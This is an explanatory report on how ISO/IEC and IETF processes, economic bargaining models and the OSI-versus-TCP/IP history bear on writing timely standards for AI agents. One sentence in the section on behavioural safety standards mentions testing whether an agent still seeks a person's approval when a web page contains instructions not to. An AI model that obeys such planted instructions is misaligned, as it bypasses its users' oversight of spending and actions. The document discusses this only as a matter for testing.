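# Which Standards Processes Can Keep Pace with AI Agents

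## Standards, standards bodies and what keeping pace means

A technical standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow, whether or not a law requires it. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, the format in which a browser requests a web page and the tests that a child's car seat must pass. Many come from formal consensus bodies, recognised organisations where national delegations draft and vote in fixed stages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work this way worldwide, as do CEN and CENELEC in Europe. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for the internet's protocols, has individuals as participants and takes no formal votes.

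An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, software or other agents. It might repair a company's code, or compare suppliers and place an order. Developers release new versions of agents every few months, but a formal standard can take years to write and then stay in force for years more. A safety standard for agents may therefore be out of date on the day it is published. That risk depends on the process that produced the standard and on the kind of standard it is.

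### Three kinds of standard

An interoperability standard lets separately built systems work together. For agents, it might specify the format in which an agent asks a calendar program for a free hour. Anyone can test such a standard by connecting two products and seeing whether the request gets through. Makers have reason to fix failures because a product that cannot connect loses customers.

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, not for its products. The rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define a management system as the set of elements an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. ISO/IEC 27001 covers management systems for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers them for AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the organisation has assigned responsibilities and assessed its risks. The same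 rules bar a management-system standard from including specifications, test methods or performance levels for the organisation's own products. A developer could therefore satisfy every clause and still ship an agent that sometimes deletes a customer's files, as long as it had a working process for assessing that risk and deciding what to do about it. One advantage of this generality is that a requirement to assess risks still applies when a new model comes out.

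A behavioural safety standard sets out what an agent may do, how to test it and how people supervise it. It might require an agent to get a person's approval before spending more than a set sum. It might also describe how a laboratory tests whether the agent still asks when a web page contains instructions not to. Delay harms these standards most because they depend most on what current agents can do and how they fail. They are also harder to check than interoperability standards, which can be tested by having two agents exchange messages, because agents that do this flawlessly can still be unsafe.

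### From proposal to International Standard

ISO and IEC published a new edition of their procedures, the Directives, in 2026. It is the first single set of rules for both organisations, and according to a circular from ISO (2026) it took effect on 5 October. Most of the votes belong to "P-members", the national standards bodies that have undertaken to participate in a given committee. A new standard passes through these stages:

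| Stage | What happens | Time in the rules | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of P-members voting, with at least four or five of them (depending on committee size) naming experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | No separate limit | Consensus in the group |
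| Committee | National bodies comment on the committee draft | 8 weeks by default, up to 16, for each draft | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds as at enquiry |
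| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | No vote |

Abstentions do not count towards any of these thresholds, and votes against a draft at enquiry or approval count only if the national body gives technical reasons. Consensus at the committee stage means general agreement and "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it may record the objection and proceed without unanimity.

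The voting and comment periods total 38 weeks with one committee draft. A committee can reduce this to 20 weeks if the chair shortens the proposal ballot and omits the committee stage, and if the draft passes the enquiry vote without technical changes, which lets it go straight to publication. The rest of the time goes to drafting, answering comments and administrative handling. A secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the enquiry draft once the committee agrees on it, and up to 16 weeks after the enquiry vote to prepare the final text. The central office then has up to 12 weeks to send that text out for its last vote and six to publish it. These limits add up to 50 weeks, more than all the voting and comment periods combined, although a secretariat can work faster than they require.

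The central office also enforces an overall limit. It automatically cancels any project that has spent more than 36 months in the work programme without reaching the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO described this to its committees as a single, stricter timeline, but it excludes some of the time a project can take. The count begins only after the proposal has passed, so it leaves out an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months. It also leaves out interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree. A behavioural safety standard with serious test methods would need a good deal of this testing. A project could follow every rule and still take more than six years from first registration to publication.

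Committees review standards periodically after publication. From 1 May 2027, each standard will carry a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect the text to stay the same. That period is at most five years for a first edition. Before it ends, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the text. Each confirmation can add up to 12 years, and a committee may confirm the same text any number of times.

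A committee can start a revision at any time without waiting for the date, even while the current edition is still at the enquiry stage. A revision needs no new proposal ballot, but it goes through the remaining stages like a new standard. Corrections and clarifications are quicker but cannot replace a revision. A correction may repair an error but may not update outdated information. A clarification, which the responsible group must provide within four weeks of accepting a request, may not alter any requirement.

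A committee that needs to publish quickly can issue a document with less standing than a full International Standard. A Technical Specification, meant for subjects still under development, requires an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, requires an eight-week ballot and a simple majority, and it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. ISO/IEC also allow standards to be kept as databases, where experts consider changes to individual entries. The default comment period is eight weeks, and there is no stability period. This procedure suits collections of separate items, such as symbols or definitions. It might suit a catalogue of test cases for agents, but it would work less well for a set of interlocking requirements.

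### From Internet-Draft to RFC

The IETF's basic rulebook, *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996, later amended), sets far fewer fixed periods. The process starts when someone posts an Internet-Draft, a public working document that lapses after six months unless a newer version replaces it. A working group discusses and rewrites the draft, largely on an open mailing list. When the group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to its area director, a member of the Internet Engineering Steering Group. The steering group reviews the draft's technical quality and announces a "last call", in which anyone may comment. The last call runs for at least two weeks, or at least four if the draft did not come from a working group. If the steering group then approves the draft, the RFC Editor publishes it as an RFC, or "Request for Comments".

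A draft must be public for two weeks before the group can recommend it, which brings the formal minimum for a working group's document to about four weeks, compared with 20 at ISO. The rules set no maximum and have no equivalent of ISO's automatic cancellation. A dispute can go from the working group's chair to the area director, then to the steering group and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

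Working groups decide by rough consensus, which requires that objections be answered but not that everyone agree. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it invites objections based on taste. Suppose an objector calls protocol X a hack and prefers the cleaner protocol Y. Others reply that they already have a lot of working code similar to X, and that the untested Y puts interoperability at risk. If the chair finds that the group has truly considered the objection, the chair may declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees.

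Rough consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with the objections, not on how many people hold them. A hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of it if the five have raised a technical problem that nobody has answered. A group may also reach it with only five in favour and a hundred against, if it has already dealt with everything the hundred raise. Trading objections does not produce consensus. Resnick pointed out that when two people each drop an objection to get their own proposal in, the document ends up with two unaddressed problems. He acknowledged that more and more of the IETF's decisions had become hard to tell apart from votes.

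This can speed a document up or slow it down. No ballot calendar delays it, and a stubborn minority cannot block it by repeating an objection. But a sound objection from even one person should stop it until someone finds an answer.

The other half of the IETF's creed, "rough consensus and running code", calls for working implementations as evidence that a specification is clear and useful. The formal requirement is weaker than the slogan suggests, because a specification enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard, and at that level the steering group does not usually require an implementation, though having one is a strong argument for approval. Only a specification that seeks promotion must show running code. Bradner's 1996 text had two higher levels, Draft Standard and Internet Standard, and RFC 6410 later removed Draft Standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner,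 2026), a draft that would replace the 1996 text, restates the current test for an Internet Standard. The test requires at least two independent implementations that work together, with wide deployment and successful operation. It also requires that the specification have no known errors that would make a new implementation fail to connect, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement.

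In 1996 Bradner advised against deploying Proposed Standards wherever disruption would matter, but Salz and Bradner treat them as good enough to deploy on the internet. So people build on standards for which running code is optional. Running code influences these standards mostly through argument in the working group, as in Resnick's example of protocols X and Y.

The IETF has no counterpart to ISO's review dates. A new version of an established Internet Standard must go through the whole process as if it were a new specification, and an RFC that nobody chooses to revise stands. The IETF's own rulebook is an example. In July 2026, the document list of its *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group showed the replacement for the 1996 text in working group last call, at its eleventh numbered revision. The minutes of the group's meeting that month record issues still under discussion (IETF,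 2026).

### Other routes to a standard

Companies also set up consortia, which are membership organisations with their own procedures, such as the World Wide Web Consortium for the web and the Wi-Fi Alliance for wireless products. In a code-first project, developers write a specification and its software together and publish both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data, began this way. Governments run processes too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen encryption algorithms through public competitions. The European Commission requests harmonised standards, including those for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Documents can also move from one process to another. ISO and IEC committees may adopt an outside organisation's published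 text, and an IETF working group may start from an outside specification if its developer hands over control of later changes. A text written quickly can thus gain formal standing later, though it may become harder to change.

### Three clocks and the age of a text

Talk of a standard's "pace" mixes up the time to a first text, the time to a revision, and the time until the revision is in use. A standard can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. For example, a working group might publish its first text within a year and then not revise it for fifteen. A code-first project might release a new version every month while most of its users stay on last year's.

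Standards bodies have least control over how soon a revision comes into use. Makers have to update products, auditors have to learn the new requirements, and a law or contract that cites a dated edition keeps that edition in use. Salz and Bradner allow an old and a new version to both remain Internet Standards in some cases, "to honor the requirements of an installed base". Shorter revision cycles are also not always better. ISO and IEC say stability dates let users rely on a text without unforeseen changes, and a laboratory cannot certify a product against requirements that change during the test.

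A simple calculation shows how the first two lengths of time combine. Call the time since a standard's authors fixed its technical knowledge its content age. Suppose they fix the content L years before publication, and a new text replaces the old one R years after publication. On its first day in force the text is already L years old, and on its last day it is L + R years old. Its age rises steadily in between, so:

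average content age in force = L + R/2

The average is 5.5 years when L = 3 and R = 5, and half a year when L = 0.25 and R = 0.5. These example inputs do not describe any particular body, although five years is the longest stability period that ISO and IEC allow for a first edition. If a committee used that full period, then confirmed the text for another 12 years before replacing it, R would be 17 and the average, with L still at 3, would be 11.5 years.

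Cutting a month from L lowers the average age by a full month, twice as much as cutting a month from R. L can be shorter than the whole time spent writing. An ISO committee can still change the technical content after the enquiry vote, until the final draft goes out for approval. If that vote succeeds, the standard is published within a few months. An L of three years describes a committee that settles its approach at the start and spends the rest of the project negotiating the wording. Committees have some reason to work this way, because significant technical changes during drafting need a two-thirds vote, and changes after the enquiry require at least one more ballot.

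If users adopt each new text D years after it comes out, the average age of the content they follow is L + D + R/2. With a one-year delay, the averages in the two examples become 6.5 years and 1.5 years. Slow adoption therefore removes much of the relative advantage of fast drafting, since the slow process's content goes from eleven times as old as the fast one's to only a little over four times as old.

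All of this measures age, not quality. Many Internet Standards still rely on US-ASCII, a character set from the 1960s, without any harm from its age, while a test suite written last month can be wrong. Within a single behavioural safety standard, a requirement to log everything an agent does could hold for a decade, while a list of known tricks for misleading agents might be out of date in months.

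How much a text's age matters depends on how fast its subject changes. One measure of agents' progress is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real paid freelance projects on which evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure and reported 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. In November 2026, a text with a content age of 5.5 years would have reflected what was known in spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while one with a content age of half a year would have reflected what was known in May 2026.

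The index measures ability at freelance work, so it is only an indirect guide to how quickly safety requirements become outdated. A rule that an agent must ask before spending money makes as much sense at a score of 41.3% as it did at 2.5%. But a rule that a person must check every piece of finished work was easy to follow when agents finished almost nothing worth checking, and it gets harder to follow as they finish more.

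## Economic models and measurements of how fast committees work

One committee can agree within a year while another, under the same ISO rules and 36-month limit, argues for four. Economists have tried to explain the difference by looking at what the members stand to gain. Firms on a committee often all want a common standard, but each would prefer one based on its own technology. When the committee needs general agreement, each firm can hold out for the standard it prefers.

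### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways for firms to settle on a compatibility standard. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, they don't negotiate, and they coordinate successfully if one firm commits to a standard and the other follows. A hybrid allows both negotiation and unilateral commitment.

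A later survey, *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), described the conflict using three quantities. If two firms adopt the same technology, each receives C, and the firm that favoured that technology receives an extra D. If each adopts its own, each receives only B, which is less than C. Each firm would therefore prefer to win the argument, but would rather lose it than end up incompatible. D might come from patents, a head start in building products, or existing customers who would have to upgrade if a different design were chosen.

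In a committee, this turns negotiation into what economists call a war of attrition. Nobody can outvote a firm that holds out, and neither firm earns anything until they agree. But the firm that gives way first loses D, so each waits for the other to concede.

The market carries the opposite risk, because a firm wins by moving first. If both move at once, they are stuck with incompatible products.

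### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Farrell and Saloner. Two firms, Alder and Birch, each have a technology. If both adopt Alder's, Alder gains $15 million and Birch gains $11 million. If both adopt Birch's, these gains are reversed. If each keeps its own, each gains $5 million. Each round of delay reduces the eventual gains by a tenth.

In each round of the committee, each firm either insists or gives way. If exactly one gives way, they have a standard. If both insist, or if both give way and so merely swap positions, they meet again. Alder would insist if it knew that Birch was about to give way, and would give way at once if it knew that Birch never would. In the symmetric solution, each firm gives way with just the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Here that probability is about 0.2. If V is what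 a firm can expect at the start of a round, then:

value of giving way = 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0.9V

value of insisting = 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.9V

Both equal V when V is about 10.7. The firms reach agreement in roughly one round out of three.

In the market, each firm either launches its own technology or waits. A firm that sees its rival launch alone will follow. The symmetric solution has each firm launching with probability one half:

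value of launching = 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10

value of waiting = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 10

For the hybrid, each round starts with a committee meeting, and if that fails, either firm may launch before the next one. The same method gives these results:

| | Average number of rounds | Chance of ending incompatible | Expected gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3.1 | 0% | $10.7 million |
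| Market | 1.3 | 33% | $10.0 million |
| Hybrid | 1.3 | 22% | $10.9 million |

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) reports the same ordering from Farrell and Saloner's paper. The committee is more likely than the market to reach a valuable consensus but usually takes longer, and the hybrid is likely to do better than both. All three do worse than a coin toss at the first meeting, which would give each firm $13 million on average.

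A larger D lengthens the delay. If the winner gets $17 million and the loser $9 million, D doubles from 4 to 8, but agreement is still worth $26 million to the two firms together. The committee then takes 5.6 rounds on average instead of 3.1.

### What the ranking depends on

The committee beats the market only if incompatibility is costly compared with delay. If a split gave each firm $10 million instead of $5 million, the market would yield $10.8 million, slightly more than the committee. The market also does better if delay is costly enough. When each round halves the value of what follows, the market yields $8.6 million and the committee $8.4 million. The second case matters for a subject that changes quickly, because a standard can lose much of its value while a committee argues. The hybrid stays ahead in both cases, partly because each of its rounds contains two chances to coordinate.

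The example also assumes that the firms are evenly matched and that neither can pay the other to give way. If everyone expected Birch to yield because Alder dominated the market, the firms would agree at the first meeting. The committee always achieves compatibility in the model because the firms keep what *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* describes as a commitment not to adopt without agreement. In practice, firms can leave a committee and launch without agreement. Chiao and colleagues pointed out that the model also leaves out committees' rules for making decisions and requiring concessions.

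The market may also be slower than it looks, because customers can wait too. Farrell and Simcoe cited evidence that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed DVD adoption, and that competition between two modem designs delayed purchases.

The largest omission is quality. Alder's and Birch's technologies are equally good, so all the time they spend arguing is wasted. In *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, Farrell (1996) analysed a war of attrition in which each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. A firm with a better proposal has more reason to hold out, so delay helps to select the better technology, though Farrell showed that the process can be too slow. Farrell and Simcoe later found, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, that an immediate random choice may do better or worse than the war of attrition, depending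 on how much it is worth to select the better technology. They also found that letting a neutral party break deadlocks can improve on both, even when that party does not know which proposal is better.

In *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, David and Monroe (1994) asked whether slow committees are instead playing a "revelation game", in which firms spend time on research and deliberation to persuade each other. If so, some of what looks like stubbornness would be people finding things out. A committee writing a test for agents might spend a year in deadlock or a year discovering that the test doesn't work, and the project's length alone would not show which.

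### Simcoe's study of the IETF

Telling these apart requires data on many committees, which the IETF's published drafts and mailing lists provide. The economist Timothy Simcoe used them to test his bargaining model. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) is a detailed manuscript of the study, and the *American Economic Review* published the final article (Simcoe 2012).

In Simcoe's model a committee has k + 1 members, each with one proposal. In every round, each member pays a cost to take part and comes up with a new version of its proposal, which it keeps if it is better than the old one. The member with the best proposal then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer may include concessions, such as a technical compromise or a promise to license patents on easy terms. The proposal becomes the standard only if everyone accepts. The payoffs are then:

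sponsor of the chosen proposal: π(q, 1; ω) − kb

each other member: π(q, 0; ω) + γb

q is the quality of the proposal, and everyone gains from higher quality. The 1 or 0 indicates whether a member's own proposal won, and ω is the value of winning. The sponsor gives each of the k other members a concession that costs the sponsor b but is worth only γb to the member, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a concession that costs the sponsor $2 million is worth $1 million to the recipient.

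The committee keeps going until the best proposal reaches a certain quality. Some of this waiting is worthwhile, because proposals improve. Simcoe proved that the committee waits too long on average exactly when winning carries a private gain (ω above 0) and concessions lose value in transfer (γ below 1). Losers want another round because it might put them in front, and any concession that would persuade them to settle takes more from the leader than it gives them.

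The model predicts that delay grows with the private gain from winning, at least under certain conditions, and shrinks as concessions become more effective. It also predicts that conflict does the most harm where concessions are least effective. Longer delay can produce a better standard in this model. But the gain in quality may be small if the concessions consist of adding everyone's favourite feature to the text.

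#### Measuring commercial conflict

Simcoe started with 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between January 1993 and December 2003. He kept the 2,601 that were revised at least once, which came from 249 groups, and followed them until June 2008. By then, 1,053 had become Proposed Standards, 553 had become documents outside the standards track, 933 had expired, and 62 were still unfinished.

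The period suited the question because the internet was becoming a business. People from private companies made up about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. As a proxy for how much money was at stake, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio for each draft, the share of organisations on the working group's mailing list with commercial addresses during the year before the draft appeared. As a second measure, he counted patents held by the organisations whose staff wrote the group's drafts.

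Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's other documents as a comparison. Informational and Experimental RFCs go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them. Nobody has to follow one, so a company has little reason to block it. In simplified form, his equation was:

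days = α × standard + β × share + τ × (standard × share) + controls

"Standard" is 1 for a Proposed Standard and 0 otherwise, and "share" is the commercial share of the mailing list. β measures the slowdown common to all of a commercial group's documents, and τ measures the extra slowdown that affects only standards.

In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard relative to the comparison documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months. Other versions of the analysis gave different sizes:

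| Version of the analysis | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Standards and other documents matched on their characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Differences within the same working group only | 5.4 | 162 |
| First-draft wording used to predict a document's track | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards only, without the comparison documents | 4.2 | 126 |

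The slowdown was between four months and a year. Sampling error alone gives the main estimate a range of about four to eleven months. The effect was strongest in applications and transport, where companies were inventing new products, and it grew over the decade. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation took about five months longer relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe read this as a sign that such authors have less to trade. However, the estimate fell to three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents only within the same group. The patent measure had no clear effect in the main comparison.

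#### What the design can show about cause

The comparison answers the simplest objections, because a slow chair or a queue at the steering group would delay Informational documents as well as standards. Lasting differences between groups, such as a subject that is always difficult, can't be the whole explanation either, because the within-group estimates compare each group with itself.

But authors can change a draft's track before it is published. One protocol for finding names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard and was then published as an Informational RFC. If the most contested drafts change track in this way, the comparison group includes contested drafts too, and the estimate is too low. To deal with this, Simcoe counted words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first version of each draft, which indicate that its authors meant it as a standard. This method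 produced the 12.3-day figure, and it assumes that drafts with many such words are not slower for some other reason, such as specifying more.

The study's design cannot show what people were doing during those eight months. More companies on a mailing list means more people who will have to implement the standard, and they may find more real faults in it than in a document that nobody has to follow. This would produce the same pattern as firms stalling to protect their own technology. Earlier drafts of Simcoe's study found that standards that took longer received more citations. That could be because delay improves quality, or because important standards attract both arguments and citations. Simcoe called the evidence of a causal link strong. It is strong evidence that commercial participation slows standards down, but the evidence that the extra time was wasted is much weaker.

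### Measured times to publication

In Simcoe's data, Proposed Standards at the IETF took an average of 774 days, or 2.1 years, which is far longer than the formal minimum of about four weeks. The comparison documents took an average of 595 days, and the drafts that expired did so after an average of 487 days.

Standards first submitted in 1993 took an average of 490 days, and those from 2001 took 1,002. The average for 2003 was lower, at 703 days, partly because it leaves out 27 drafts that were still unfinished when the count ended. Across the whole period, standards slowed by about 49 days a year and the comparison documents by 31. Much of the slowdown was therefore common to both, so conflict over standards can't fully explain it. The IETF was also handling far more drafts, with 58 in the 1993 sample and 379 in the 2001 sample.

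The IETF's 774 days and ISO's 36 months measure different things, so they don't show that the IETF was a year faster. ISO's figure is a maximum, while Simcoe's 774 days is an average over drafts that succeeded. ISO's count starts when a proposal is approved, perhaps before any text exists, and stops before the final vote. Simcoe's runs from the first posted draft to the last revision, so it leaves out the final editing.

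The products also differ, since one subject may need many Proposed Standards. The working group on IP Security, which protects traffic between computers, published 54 RFCs in Simcoe's sample. An ISO committee might put comparable material into a few long documents. Splitting the work into more documents shortens the time each one takes without shortening the whole job. Simcoe's cohorts end in 2003, so they are a poor guide to how long an RFC takes today.

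These times also overstate how old the content was at publication. The 773 standards in Simcoe's main analysis averaged 702 days and 7.6 revisions, or about one revision every three months. If the later revisions changed substance, not just wording, L in the formula for content age could be much shorter than two years.

### Choosing a friendly body

A company that expects a long fight in one committee may take its technology to another. Economists have modelled this by treating a standards body as a certifier, one of several roles that Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, listed alongside bargaining forum, licensing arrangement and research consortium. The main model is by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole. As Chiao and colleagues restated it, the users' benefit from a technology is:

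U = a + b + c

Everyone knows the technology's apparent strength, a. Users cannot observe its hidden quality, b, but a standards body can discover it. The sponsor chooses what concessions to make to users, c, and these reduce its profit, π. Users adopt the technology only if they expect their benefit, U, to be at least zero. The body endorses the technology if U + απ is at least zero, where α is the weight the body puts on the sponsor's profit.

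A body with a high α will endorse technologies with a lower b, so its approval gives users less information. A sponsor whose technology is plainly strong picks such a friendly body and concedes little, because users will adopt the technology anyway. A sponsor with a weaker technology has to go to a stricter body, whose approval is more convincing to users, and must concede more.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies. The more a body favoured sponsors, the fewer concessions it required of them, and this pattern was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Bodies in more mature fields, where the researchers expected sponsors to have stronger technologies, tended to favour sponsors more. These are correlations between the rules of organisations, so they do not show why any given company chose a particular body.

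Competition between standards bodies does not necessarily produce a single standard sooner. The supporters of Blu-ray and HD-DVD each set up their own forum, and Farrell and Simcoe used the case to show how separate forums can make each side less willing to compromise before a standards war. The IETF limits rival forums within its own organization by requiring its steering group to approve every new working group.

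The model's protection for users is also weaker when the standard concerns safety. Users refuse a technology they expect to harm them, but an agent that sends abusive messages or floods a website with requests harms people who never chose it. Their losses don't affect adoption, so adoption gives the sponsor and the body no reason to consider them. A company with a popular agent could therefore shop for a lenient behavioural standard more easily than for a poor interoperability standard.

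### Conflict under rough consensus

The IETF had open membership, no formal voting and a tradition of running code throughout the decade when its standard-setting slowed. Farrell and Simcoe compared "rough consensus and running code" to the hybrid in Farrell and Saloner's model, because it encourages firms to experiment without waiting for the committee to resolve every issue. Running code can shorten an argument about whether a design works, but it can also raise the stakes, because a firm with its own code has something to lose if the group chooses a different design.

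Farrell and Simcoe reported that smaller bodies such as consortia still suffer delays when their members have conflicting interests in commercially important technology. They noted that committees can start before firms commit to rival designs, but that companies then have little reason to contribute technology with no market in sight, so the work depends on universities and government laboratories. The makers of AI agents already have products to protect. A protocol that matches one company's software saves it a redesign, and a safety test that its agent already passes gives it a lead over rivals whose agents fail. These conflicting interests may slow any process that needs those companies' agreement, including the IETF's.

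## OSI against TCP/IP, 1977 to 1995

In the 1980s, two groups of engineers wrote rival standards for connecting computers of different makes. One worked through ISO's committees on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The other worked for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, on TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries the internet's traffic. Many governments and large computer makers backed OSI, but TCP/IP won. The two groups differed in who paid them, what their documents cost and whom they had to satisfy. Any of these differences might explain the result, though people often cite it as proof that running code beats committees.

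### A working group splits

OSI and TCP/IP both grew out of the International Network Working Group, which began in 1972 with Vint Cerf as chairman. *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), by the historian Andrew Russell, recounts that the group promoted French engineer Louis Pouzin's "datagram" design, in which a computer cuts a message into packets and sends each one separately, without first setting up a connection to the receiver. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which set up a connection first, as a telephone call does, and suited their existing businesses.

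The group took about three years to agree on a protocol. In 1975 Cerf and Pouzin submitted it to the CCITT, the international standards committee for telephone and telegraph services, where telecom engineers rejected it as too risky and untested. Pouzin said they had no objection to packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". Cerf resigned as chairman and went to ARPA to work with Robert Kahn, with whom he had published a design in 1974 that drew on Pouzin's datagrams. Many of the group's other members went to ISO, hoping to standardize datagrams there.

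### OSI in ISO's committees

ISO took up the subject in March 1977. According to James Pelkey's *History of Computer Communications*, one ISO committee rejected the work because the protocols were "not mature enough", but a week later its parent committee approved it and set up a new subcommittee. In Pelkey's account, the parent committee overrode the US delegation, but Russell wrote that US representatives supported the British proposal.

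The subcommittee first met from 28 February to 2 March 1978. Zimmermann reported in *OSI Reference Model* (1980) that it adopted a seven-layer architecture after 18 months of study and discussion. The bottom layer deals with cables and other physical media, the fourth with moving data reliably between computers, and the seventh with applications such as email. Each layer would have its own standards, so several groups could work at once. John Day, a member of the US delegation, wrote with Zimmermann in 1983 that OSI "would have to lead rather than follow commercial development".

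The OSI work soon grew very large. A member of the US committee told the interviewer Charles Severance that the committee had more than 140 people and met at least six times a year, for a week or two each time. Seventeen countries eventually took part, and at least one OSI group was meeting somewhere in the world during more than 40 weeks of the year. Russell found that delegates argued even over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

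The more basic disagreement was still over whether to use datagrams or circuits. At the end of 1979, according to Pelkey's chapter *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, the draft model assumed that computers would set up connections, although the leading local networks already used datagrams. The computer and telecom engineers never settled the question and put both designs into OSI. The transport layer, one layer up, also got more than one design. In January 1981, according to a later chapter of the same history, the European computer makers' association standardised five classes of transport protocol. Class 2 matched the CCITT's own standard, and class 4, or TP-4, did much the same job as TCP. Two products could each follow OSI and still be unable to connect because their makers had chosen different options.

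ISO published the reference model in 1984, according to Russell's text and a history by JTC 1, the ISO and IEC committee for information technology, though Russell's timeline gives May 1983. Much of the architecture was about five years old by then. The model was only a framework, so committees also had to write protocols for each layer before two computers could exchange a message. Each protocol had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard.

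### TCP/IP at ARPA

ARPA's researchers built early versions of their protocol, used them and changed them. A 1985 report from the National Academies attributed the major revisions of the 1970s largely to this experience. The original protocol became two: IP, which carries packets from one network to another, and TCP, which puts them back in order and resends any that go missing.

ARPA then made its contractors switch from NCP to TCP/IP. In November 1981, when several computers on its network, the ARPANET, already ran the new protocols, Jon Postel's *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (1981) set deadlines of 1 January 1982 for the others to start work and 1 January 1983 for them to finish. In a message reproduced in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, Postel pointed out that a simple change to the network's switching computers would let them discard all traffic in the old protocol. Bärwolff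 (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, read the plan and progress reports as describing a change that lasted from early 1982 to around the middle of 1983, although other accounts often describe a single day on which everyone changed over.

By then nine years had passed since Cerf and Kahn's paper, longer than OSI took to go from a new subcommittee to a published model. TCP/IP was faster only in getting a first version into use, where people could find its faults.

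Dave Crocker, a veteran of internet standards work, compared the two processes in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026):

| | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Tightly limited | Fairly open, and completely open from about 1987 |
| Where the work happened | Occasional long meetings in person | Email, with meetings for the hardest points |
| Documents | On sale | Free to read, drafts included |
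| Decisions | Unanimity | Rough consensus |
| Prototypes | Not usual, as far as Crocker knew | Usual, and sometimes compulsory |
| Attitude to time | Casual, with schedules in years | Urgent |

Crocker worked on the internet's side, and some of these entries are open to dispute. Russell took nearly the opposite view of participation. ISO's rules gave every interested party a right to take part, and he called this commitment to openness OSI's fatal flaw. The two accounts partly describe different kinds of openness. ISO was open to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including those that would gain from delay. Any engineer could read and criticise ARPA's drafts, but ARPA chose whom to pay. Crocker added that most internet standards now take years too.

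### Governments choose OSI

In February 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended that the Defense Department adopt OSI's TP-4 alongside TCP and eventually use only OSI protocols. According to Pelkey's history, the council's committee had found few functional differences between TP-4 and TCP. The department, which was the main sponsor of TCP/IP, was then planning to stop using it.

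The civilian side of the government went further with the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a list of OSI protocols that federal agencies had to specify when they bought network products. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) dates the first edition to 24 August 1988, and *GOSIP Overview* dates its adoption to 15 February 1989. Both give 15 August 1990 as the date the requirement took effect.

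The rule did not force agencies to use OSI. The head of an agency could waive it if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cost too much. Agencies could also keep buying other protocols alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", so an agency could buy OSI software to satisfy the rule and still run its network on TCP/IP. The rule was also slow to cover new protocols. Those that NIST added in April 1991 became compulsory only for purchases that began after 3 October 1992, 18 months later.

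Few people at the time thought the contest was over. According to the RFC Editor's *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*, the leaders of the internet's own standards bodies agreed in January 1991 that TCP/IP and OSI would coexist for a long time. The same year an industry report by Datapro (1991) predicted that GOSIP would give federal users a newer and more functional set of standards, as TCP/IP had done in the 1980s.

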